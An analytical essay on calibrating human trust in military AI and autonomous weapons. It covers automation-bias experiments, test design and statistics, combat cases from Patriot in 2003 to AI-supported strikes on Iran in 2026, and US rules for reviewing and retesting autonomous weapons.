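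Field studies have smaller samples, but their participants face real risks. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports first-year results from interviews with F-16 pilots about the system that automatically pulls their aircraft up before it hits the ground. The pilots generally trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives, but kept what the researchers called a healthy scepticism. Less reassuringly, the study also found that a display cue showing when an automatic pull-up is near could change how pilots fly, presumably by letting them judge how much closer to the ground they can go.

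This is stronger evidence than a survey of people imagining a system, but the F-16 system is unusually easy to judge because it does one thing and the pilot can see after a save that it was right.

In its air combat programme, DARPA looked for signs of trust beyond pilots' own accounts. Researchers put sensors in the cockpit of a small jet trainer to record pilots' physical responses and where they looked. A pilot who kept checking on the AI instead of doing a separate task was presumably relying on it less. Such measures capture reliance as it happens, but they do not show whether that reliance is justified.

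Questionnaires remain the cheapest way to measure trust. The Trust of Automated Systems Test, which Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, consists of nine statements. Some concern how well users think they understand the system, and the others how well they think it performs. Separating the two is useful because if corporals rate a drone's performance highly but say they don't understand its limits, the army has a training problem. The scores still have to be compared with the drone's actual performance, since a high rating for a drone that performs poorly means its operators trust it too much.

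### What makes reliance more appropriate

Practice helps if it includes the machine's failures. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A corporal who trains only on footage where the network works well learns not to bother looking for herself. Trainers could add flights over woods and snow, where the network does badly, and show her afterwards what it missed. They have to be careful how many failures they include, however. Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that one failure can make people distrust a system that is normally very reliable.

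General attitudes are a poor guide to who needs this training. Lee and See describe an experiment that sorted people by how complacent they were about automation. When the machine's reliability stayed constant, the more complacent group detected 53% of its failures and the less complacent group only 19%, the reverse of what most people would expect. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs more research. Experience can also either increase or decrease reliance. In another experiment Lee and See describe, pilots relied on automation more than students did, whereas the West Point cadets relied on advice less than civilians. The tasks differed, so a force should not assume that experienced operators will be either more or less cautious.

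Explanations have a mixed record. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people are more likely to trust a machine wrongly if its explanations are simplistic or hard to follow, especially if they know little about AI. Measures that make people check for themselves work better. The drone's tablet could ask the corporal to classify a vehicle before showing the network's answer. That would take her a few seconds each time, so it might suit a request for artillery better than a routine report.

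Showing a system's uncertainty helps an operator decide where to look. In the earlier example of confidence scores, 240 of the 1,000 boxes were wrong. If she has time to check only 200 carefully, a random choice would include about 48 errors, while the 200 lowest-scoring boxes would include 100. This benefit depends on the scores staying informative in the theatre. The confidence scores of the US Air Force's missile-recognition program stayed high even when it was usually wrong, so displaying them would have made matters worse.

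Time pressure and workload can prevent an operator from acting on her doubts about a system. With 40 alerts an hour, she has an average of 90 seconds for each, but with 400 she has nine seconds, and the useful checks may take 20. Her trust then hardly matters, because she has no time to check. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a conference where Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes counter-drone weapons, stressed how much trust matters when an operator has only seconds to respond to a swarm. In such cases the force has to decide largely in advance how far to rely on the system, through testing and limits on use.

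Other people's expectations also affect what operators do. Lee and See note that reputation and gossip can shape trust before someone has direct experience of a system. Lushenko adds that some people trust AI because they see others using it, and that leaders' example is likely to have a strong effect in the military. Organisational habit can matter as much as individual judgement. Horowitz and Kahn note that an established practice of defaulting to automated settings contributed to the fatal Patriot missile accidents of 2003. If the company commander questions the corporal only when she overrules the network, she will probably agree with it more often.

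### Commanders and airmen on agents in 2026

The American forces are now encouraging people to use AI. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) reports that a poster in the Pentagon reads "I want YOU to use AI" and that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has reached 1.5 million users. Smith (2026), an Air Force staff sergeant, quotes the defence secretary's promise of an "AI-first warfighting force" in *Trust Cannot Be Coded*. These figures and slogans show adoption, but not whether users catch the AI's errors.

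In *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, the transcript of an Air & Space Forces Association panel, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey of the US Air Force described his aim for agents as "high trust human machine teams". High trust is a good aim only for a system that deserves it. Cropsey gave more useful advice earlier, when he was a major general. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he favoured narrow uses, at least at first, because people then have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like and can check them. Agents make such checking harder, because they are attractive for work with many steps that no one wants to do by hand.

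*Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, argued that simulations and exercises would be key to building operators' trust in the uncrewed jets that will accompany fighters. His argument fits the evidence on practice, provided the exercises include the jets' failures. The same month, Kendall also said "Let the AI do it" when comparing machines with human operators (Stassis, *'Let the AI do it'*, 2026). Defense One's *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort is a different goal from calibration. The new permissions may matter most, because they determine what an agent can do before anyone checks its work.

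None of the experiments described here used a language model. Their participants could check an aircraft's wing or tail against a guide, at least in the easier rounds. An officer who receives a written plan from an agent has no such guide, and Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs. Officers may therefore find it harder to judge when to rely on agents than the aircraft results suggest, but separate experiments are needed to test this.

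### From a survey to a company in the field

The experiments differ from the corporal's job in ways that could make the problem look smaller or larger than it is. Participants answered before seeing the advice, whereas the corporal sees the box and the image together, which makes it harder to form an independent view. Participants also always received either advice or a notice that none was available, so the experiments could measure only errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation. The worst case for the infantry company is an error of omission, in which the system misses a hidden tank and the soldiers fail to act because they saw no alert.

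A mistake in the survey had no consequences for the cadets, who received a small course bonus for finishing whether or not their answers were right. Soldiers whose friends are in the leading vehicle may look much harder, or stress and lack of sleep may make them look less. The surveys also lasted minutes, while reliance on a drone develops over weeks as the operator sees it succeed and fail. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), a study of highly automated driving, described research on how trust becomes calibrated as rather scarce, and Kahn and colleagues made a similar complaint about military evidence in 2026.

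None of the participants faced an enemy who was trying to exploit their trust. An enemy could set out a few cheap decoys that the network labels as tanks, wait until operators began to ignore the boxes it draws around targets, and then send real tanks.

### What testers have to measure

The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI requires testers to evaluate people and machines together. Testers must examine whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it operates outside its expected limits, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. Testers also look at usability, response times and the quality of instructions. The manual calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments" of operators, which could include measures like those from DARPA's cockpit.

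One item is the "existence of confidence between the user" and the system. Read literally, this item would be satisfied if the corporal had complete confidence in a network that missed half the tanks. The requirement to test whether she recognises unexpected behaviour is much more useful, because it can reveal misplaced confidence. But the manual does not require teams to measure how many of the network's correct answers she accepts and how many of its wrong answers she corrects, the two rates that determine whether she improves its answers.

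The department's definitions don't fill this gap. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) explain in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* that the department follows the US standards institute in separating trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. The distinction is sound, but the definition of trustworthiness they quote comes from information security. It concerns whether a system keeps its data confidential, intact and available, so a system could meet this definition and still be unable to find tanks.

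The two rates are simple to measure in principle. Testers could give 20 corporals recorded flights in which the position of every vehicle is known, show the network's boxes to half of the corporals, and compare the two groups' results. They could then repeat the test with less time for each image, or after the corporals have gone a night without sleep. The group without boxes would also show how many vehicles soldiers find unaided, which the formula leaves out.

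Good networks make few errors, so it is hard to measure how often an operator corrects them. If a corporal sees 100 answers from a network that is right 90% of the time, she has only ten errors to correct. Suppose she corrects two. The 95% confidence interval for her true correction rate runs from about 3% to 56%, so testers can't tell whether she is above or below the 45% she needs. With 1,000 answers and 20 corrections out of 100 errors, the interval narrows to between 13% and 29%, which is entirely below 45%. Testers could shorten the test by planting extra errors, but an operator who notices that the network is often wrong will probably start to check it more carefully than she would in the field. It is better to keep errors as rare as they would be in use, pool the results of many corporals, and accept a longer test.

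## What wartime use and accidents show

War provides evidence that no test range can, because the enemy is real. But combat records are observational evidence, because nobody controlled the conditions. In a test, the testers can decide which soldiers see the network's detections, and they know where the vehicles are because they placed them. In a war, units use a system where they expect it to help, the enemy chooses what to show it, and often nobody visits the site afterwards to check what a strike hit.

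### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors. Its classification rules were conventional software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but it was not generally tasked with shooting down aircraft.

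The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed eight intercepts, and the ninth probably succeeded. If all nine succeeded, the zero-failure rule supports a claim that Patriot fails against fewer than about 28% of such missiles. The missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight, although their short range made them harder to stop.

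Patriot also destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. It had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

The panel found that the data were often too poor to determine exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls. The electronic system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves had performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars, so a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but the nine missiles flew during 30 days in which coalition aircraft made some 41,000 sorties over Iraq.

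The error rate differs greatly depending on whether it is measured per engagement or per sortie. Two of the 11 engagements by American units were mistakes, or 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 52%. But only one coalition sortie in 20,500 ended in a Patriot shootdown. If the same system, with the same error rate per sortie, had faced 200 missiles and 4,000 friendly sorties, it would probably have shot down no friendly aircraft, and on average about one engagement in 1,000 would have been a mistake. Patriot's design was reasonable for a war like that, but it was used in one with far fewer missiles and far more friendly sorties.

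*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study, reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users.) Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested that assumption. In the Tornado's case, the operators had less than ten seconds to catch the error.

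The Army's inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly for crews with so little training. Hawley puts much of the blame on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, when they added automation step by step and kept drilling crews in routines. Hawley acknowledges that some of the warnings may look clearer in hindsight, but a later test supports the diagnosis. When the Army tested new software in 2006, partly to address the failures in Iraq, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software mostly left out the problems with operators and training.

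### Lavender and the sample of several hundred

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into an Israeli system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants.

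The officers said that the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. This contradicts the officers' central claim, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the system. The reported check is still worth examining because other forces will be tempted to approve systems the same way.

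A random sample is the right way to estimate how many names on a list are correct. If the staff checked 300 people and confirmed 270, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct names would run from about 86% to 93%. On a list of 37,000, that would mean roughly 2,500 to 5,200 people were marked by mistake, so the sample is large enough to establish that there are thousands of errors. A larger sample would not settle whether a force may legally or morally act on such a list.

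The estimate also depends on how the checkers decided who was a militant. If they read the same phone records that had produced the score, they would tend to repeat its mistakes. For example, if they confirmed every real militant and half of the other people on the list, they would have rated a list that was only 80% correct as 90% correct.

The result also applies only to one list at one threshold. The officers said the number of people marked depended on where commanders set the threshold. Suppose a list of 20,000 people is 90% correct, and commanders lower the threshold to add 10,000 more, of whom only 60% are militants. Errors rise from 2,000 to 6,000, even though the original check was sound.

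The sample also doesn't show whether a particular strike is acceptable. Affiliation with Hamas doesn't by itself make someone a lawful target, and checking names doesn't show who else is in the house. Only a review of each case can establish this, and it takes time. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, the review would take more than 12,000 hours. The 20-second review could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but would rarely catch a man misidentified because of his phone.

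### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine fly small explosive drones by radio and jam each other's links. Jamming is worst near the target, where the pilot most needs the video feed. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen and an onboard vision program steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, even if the link fails.

The most widely repeated figures come from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An improvement is plausible because autonomous navigation removes a well-understood cause of failure. The exact numbers are less certain because they are round estimates from people close to the drones' makers and users, without published data on flights, targets or weather.

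It is also unclear which flights such a percentage includes. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones. Twenty crash or get lost on the way, jamming stops 30 before the pilot can select a target, and ten find no target. The program takes over on the remaining 40, and 30 of those hit their targets. The manufacturer can truthfully report a success rate of 75%, even though the unit needs more than three drones for every hit.

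Pilots also decide when to use the program. It will look better than it is if they keep it for vehicles in the open and attack difficult targets by hand, and worse if they use it only under the heaviest jamming. The comparison has also changed, because both armies now fly many drones that are controlled through a thin optical fibre and cannot be jammed by radio. A program that copes with a lost link has a much smaller advantage over these drones than in the older figures.

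In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone maker says that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of camouflaged targets. An enemy who learns of this weakness needs only nets and branches to exploit it. The drone maker gives no count to support the claim, but it is more believable than a boast because a seller has little reason to exaggerate a fault in this kind of product.

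The best-documented case of a performance result becoming outdated concerns a conventional weapon. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. A trial that took two months to plan, run and write up would have reported a success rate that no longer held. Vision programs don't rely on satellite signals, so the same jamming would not defeat them, but smoke, nets and decoys might do so just as quickly.

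### From Somalia to Iran

American forces have used Maven in combat since its early trials in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm there increased when AI was introduced, and found no evidence that AI reduced it. This gives reason to doubt that such tools make strikes more precise. It is weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase, because the US government also loosened its rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in 2017, the year the project began. The special operators who first received the software there reportedly disconnected it. If so, it can have had little effect on the strikes that followed.

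Maven Smart System was used on a much larger scale against Iran. Operation Epic Fury, the American part of a joint campaign with Israel, began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing a total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Maven supported almost all of the American strikes, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

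Saying that AI "supported" a military operation can mean many things. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, confirmed only that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data (The Truth International, *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*). He stressed that people always made the final decision.

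Accounts differ more sharply about Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Livingstone says it ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike, and attributes "hundreds of strike coordinates" to the software as a whole. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic says that Claude was used extensively in the war but did not draw up target lists.

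Some of this disagreement may be about words. A newspaper could use "generating targets" for finding a new target, ranking one that analysts had already listed or writing a paragraph about it, although these tasks can fail in different ways. The interested parties also had reasons to choose their words, since Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use and the Pentagon was defending its conduct of a war.

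None of these accounts gives an error rate. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely performed their tasks as programmed, but that the people behind them might have been unable to keep up. Performing as programmed is a matter of verification, whereas validation concerns whether the systems helped to win the war. On validation, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A count of strikes measures how much a force did, but many of those strikes could have been wrong or useless.

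### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian officials counted more than 150 dead, including around 120 schoolchildren, and other reports give totals up to about 170.

American forces were almost certainly responsible for the strike on the school, though Washington has not formally accepted responsibility. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that an initial military inquiry found US responsibility likely and that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe it. The mission saw no evidence of military use of the school and concluded that the strike was a war crime because the attackers had recklessly failed to verify the target. The legal commentary *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes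 in Iran* (Rona, 2026) argues that the mission could have made a more convincing case. President Trump said in June that nobody had hit the school on purpose.

There are several accounts of why the building was a target:

- People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had taken the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school, as Livingstone reports.
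- One person familiar with the strike said the building was on the approved list as a factory, and another said an arms depot in the same area was a target. Both spoke to the Washington Post, whose report The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried.
- Years earlier an analyst had noticed changes at the site, but the note was missed because the relevant systems did not exchange data. The Decoder takes this from the Los Angeles Times.
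- The UN mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there.

These accounts may be compatible. The missed note could explain why the data were old, old data could describe a school as a factory, and a report about a commander could explain why the site was attacked that day. But this is a guess, and only the investigators have the records to test it.

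AI's role in the US strike on the Minab school in Iran is unknown. Sources told Semafor that people were to blame (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike, sources say*). The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered functions. Neither account rules out an indirect role for AI, and each possible role would need a different remedy.

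| Possible role of AI at Minab | What would have to change |
|---|---|
| It picked out the building as military | Tests on buildings whose use has changed |
| It ranked a building that analysts had already listed | A check on the age of the data before ranking |
| It drafted the justification that reviewers read | Tests of whether reviewers notice a false justification |
| It had no part in this strike, but left reviewers with more targets to check | More reviewers or fewer strikes |
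| None | The database and the procedures around it |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that whether or not the strike involved Claude, "a human made that final call", according to Amnesty International USA. Human approval bears on who is responsible, but it does not show that the person was able to catch the error. Semafor notes that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare old pictures with new ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. A person who approves a strike using the same outdated information adds no independent evidence. Software that compared the pictures automatically might have flagged the changes, so the case is not simply an argument for using less AI.

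Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on automation bias make that a reasonable worry, but the pace of the strikes does not prove it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 14 reviewers working at any one time could give each target 20 minutes, and planners probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before. To judge the review, an investigator would need to know how many people did it, how long they took and how many targets they rejected.

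Those facts remain secret. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that there was still no final official account more than 120 days after the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites CNN's report that the Pentagon delayed a separate review of the intelligence. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to restrict the defence secretary's travel funds until he released the investigation, but by mid-September the Pentagon had published no findings.

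### How a combat record can mislead

Maven's error rate over Iran can't be calculated from the strikes on Minab and on a sports centre in Lamerd, which the UN mission also condemned. Counting them as two errors in 13,000 strikes gives a rate of about one in 6,500, but this assumes that somebody investigated the other strikes as thoroughly and found nothing wrong. It also assumes that Maven caused both errors, and Central Command denies that American forces launched any strike into Lamerd that day.

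Maven supported almost all of the strikes, so there is also no comparison group of similar strikes carried out without it. Comparing the results with those of an earlier war would mix the software's effect with the effects of different weapons, rules and enemies.

Even when units report honestly, their records overstate success because good results are easier to confirm. Suppose a unit makes 100 strikes, 80 on the right target and 20 on the wrong one. A burning tank is easy to see from the air, so the unit confirms the outcome of 70% of the good strikes but only 20% of the bad ones. Its records then contain 56 successes and four errors, a success rate of 93% when the true rate is 80%. Missed targets may not be recorded at all.

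Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to correct such errors. When Airwars and The Independent examined a mistaken American strike of February 2024, they had to ask Central Command whether AI had caused the error, because they could not determine this from the rubble. Secrecy also makes evidence look more plentiful than it is. Dozens of articles describe AI's part in the Iran campaign, but many repeat the same few reports by CNN and two or three newspapers, which rely on unnamed officials. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492*, a public entry on Minab compiled from press coverage, appropriately makes frequent use of words such as "purportedly" and "reportedly". Ten articles that depend on one source provide about as much evidence as one article, just as consecutive frames of video do not count as separate trials.

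Manufacturers add a further bias, because a company can choose which month, unit and flights to advertise, and an army that has just bought its product may be reluctant to contradict the company.

### Records that would make combat data usable

A force can at least partly fix most of these problems by deciding before the fighting what it will record. For the reconnaissance drone, a useful log would contain the answers to the following questions.

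| What the force records | What it can then find out |
|---|---|
| Software version and alert threshold | Which system the result belongs to |
| The images used, with time and place | Whether conditions were inside the operating envelope |
| Every alert and score, including those the operator dismissed | How often alerts are right |
| What the operator saw, decided and how long she took | Whether her review worked as a check |
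| A random sample of images without alerts | What the network misses |

For a planning system such as Maven, the log would also need to record the date and origin of every piece of intelligence behind a target, and which software version handled it. An investigator could then quickly fill in the right row of the Minab table. The version matters because the Pentagon now wants new language models in use within 30 days of release, so a model logged in March may no longer be in use by summer.

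A busy unit is more likely to skip the sample of images without alerts than any other entry. Ten hours of flying at one image a second produces about 36,000 images. Suppose analysts look closely at 1,000 randomly chosen images without an alert and find tanks in two. The best estimate is then that the network missed tanks in about 72 images, but the true number could be from about 9 to 260. Even this rough estimate is better than none, but a force would need to pool samples from many companies before it could say much about missed tanks.

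Logs record what the system and its operator did. To learn whether they were right, the force needs damage assessment, which means finding out what a strike hit. Analysts should do this without knowing what the network reported, or they will tend to see what they expect. They should also examine a random selection of strikes, including ones that nobody has complained about, and accept evidence from residents, hospitals and outside investigators. This work requires staff, and the Pentagon hired about 166 people under its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, according to Lawfare. The plan also included instructions to use AI tools to lower the risk of such harm.

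A force can even create a comparison group with little extra work. On randomly chosen flights, the network could run with its boxes hidden while the corporal searches the video herself. Analysts could later compare what each found. This seems acceptable for an unarmed drone over a quiet sector, but few commanders would agree to it just before an attack.

Near misses are the most neglected source of evidence. For Patriot, a near miss would be a friendly aircraft that the system classified as a missile but did not fire on. Accidents are too rare to measure well. Based on two shootdowns, the expected number in such a campaign could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7. If the same batteries had logged 100 near misses, analysts could have estimated the expected number of near misses to within about 20%, and engineers would have had 100 cases to study before anyone died.

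People report near misses only if doing so won't ruin their careers, which is why civil aviation protects pilots who report most kinds of honest mistake. A military force would need to offer similar protection and let people send reports somewhere other than the office that bought the system. Someone also has to act on the reports. The fault in Patriot's identification of friendly aircraft had appeared repeatedly in exercises, and the Defense Science Board remained "puzzled" that it had never received enough support to be fixed properly.

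## What rules require and audits find

Tests before the Iraq war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the US Army deployed it with the fault only partly fixed. Test results help only if someone has a duty to obtain them, read them and hold back a system that falls short. Armed forces assign that duty through approval rules, and auditors sometimes check whether officials carry it out.

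### Which weapons the American directive covers

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons whether or not they use learning. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

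In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the January 2023 directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Some of the 2023 provisions may therefore have changed.

| System | Covered by the 2023 directive? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The corporal's unarmed reconnaissance drone | No | No |
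| An armed drone that attacks only the tank she selects | Yes | No |
| A supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | Yes | No |
| An armed drone that attacks any armoured vehicle it finds in a square | Yes | Yes, before development and before fielding |

The last drone counts as autonomous because a general class of targets, or even one model of tank, is not a "specific target group". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) suggests that the Pentagon has left the limits of such a group unclear. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks nearby, it is uncertain under the definition whether an operator selected those targets.

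Classification also depends on how a force intends to use a weapon. Anduril's Altius drones seem able to carry out a whole attack alone, according to Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each attack. A force that uses the drones with that approval can treat them as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. Programmes should document that classification, and commanders need approval to use the weapon more freely. Even so, the only difference between a semi-autonomous weapon and an autonomous one may be a software setting and an order.

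The directive excludes unarmed systems, so it does not cover the corporal's drone, although the drone's errors can kill soldiers or direct shells at a farmer. Planning software such as Maven Smart System is probably outside the directive too, because it is not a weapon. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that suggest or prioritise targets, so it is hard to tell where the directive's coverage ends when software and weapons share a network. Other test rules still apply to these systems, including the Pentagon's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI.

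In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text doesn't require this. It says weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase American diplomats described in 2016 as deliberately flexible. The senior review exists to consider weapons that need no further human decision once activated.

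### What reviewers must verify before fielding

The armed drone that searches a square for armoured vehicles would need approval from three Pentagon officials before formal development: the head of policy, the head of research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It would need a second review before fielding, with the head of acquisition replacing the head of research and engineering.

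At the second review, reviewers verify that tests assessed the drone's performance under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Operators must have shown that they can use it with appropriate judgement and understand its limits, and the controls must make it clear how to switch functions off. There must be monitoring to detect changes in the environment, the input data or the way units use the weapon. Lawyers must also have finished their review.

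The Department of Defense requires weapons to "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and to finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. This is demanding in principle, but the department asks for "sufficient confidence" without giving a number. Under the zero-failure rule, 59 engagements without an error support a claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of engagements go wrong. Reviewers might accept that evidence for a weapon used over open sea but reject it for one used near a town.

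A fixed number for every weapon would make little sense, and the department links the standard to the consequences of an unintended engagement. But outsiders can't find out what standard reviewers applied. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it has used the review process or for which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

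Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review because they defend people, vehicles or bases against equipment such as incoming missiles, with an operator supervising. They are used for their speed, and requiring human approval for each shot could defeat that purpose. Patriot's missile-defence role would probably qualify for the exemption, yet Patriot is the best-documented case of automated engagement killing friendly aircrew. Exempt weapons still have to go through realistic testing. They skip only the senior review, where reviewers might have asked why Patriot crews had so little training in the system's known faults.

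The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Notification at least lets legislators ask whether waivers meant for urgent cases are being used routinely.

### When a change requires new tests

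Any change to a weapon after it enters service must go through appropriate tests to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. If the weapon gains a new operating state, such as a mode for searching woods, the director of operational testing can order tests of its behaviour in that state. A change in how the weapon switches between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

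Those triggers suit hand-written software better than a neural network. If engineers retrain the armed drone on pictures of tanks under camouflage nets, it still searches, tracks and attacks in the same sequence, so it arguably has no new state or transition. But it may now mistake different tractors for tanks than before. The general duty to test changes still applies, but how much to test is left to judgement. The drone needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved.

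If the weapon stays the same and the enemy adapts, the service that owns the weapon has to notice the change and arrange any extra tests. This comes close to an expiry condition for evidence, but nobody has to state in advance which event will make a result no longer valid. A service that wants to keep using a weapon also has a reason not to check carefully for such changes.

The Department of Defense wants engineers to be able to reprogram weapons quickly, and asks for a demonstration of this before fielding. Quick reprogramming helps against an enemy who adapts, but it makes the retesting rule harder to follow. If engineers can retrain a network overnight but a proper retest takes three weeks, the force must either wait or field a version that nobody has adequately tested.

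Trump's memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no supplier can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This may stop a company from replacing the language model behind a planning tool without telling the testers, but it would not address changes in behaviour caused by a model's stored memory.

### Legal reviews of weapons that change

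Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires parties that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia are parties. The United States is not, but the Department of Defense requires legal reviews when it acquires or modifies autonomous weapons.

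Lawyers reviewing an artillery shell can ask how far it typically lands from its aim point and whether its effects can be limited to a military target. For a weapon that chooses its own targets, they also have to ask how often, and where, it chooses wrongly, which they can answer only with the testers' help. If nobody tested a drone near farm machinery, the review has little basis for approving its use over farmland at harvest time. An honest review might therefore approve it only for open sea or empty desert.

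Retraining also complicates legal review. Suppose lawyers approve a drone whose network mistakes one tractor in 100 for a tank. Engineers retrain it for snow, and it now mistakes four in 100. The airframe, warhead and mission are the same, so the engineers may not think to consult a lawyer, even though the approval relied on the old error rate. If a system learns in use, its error rate could change in the same way during a mission.

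A state could require a new review after every retraining, but that may be too slow in a war. It could instead approve a range of performance in advance, for example by allowing retraining as long as the system mistakes no more than two tractors in 100 for tanks on a fixed set of tests. Someone would then have to run those tests after every change and reject any version outside the range. For systems that learn in use, the simplest legal answer is to keep the model fixed, as British aviation regulators already recommend for early applications.

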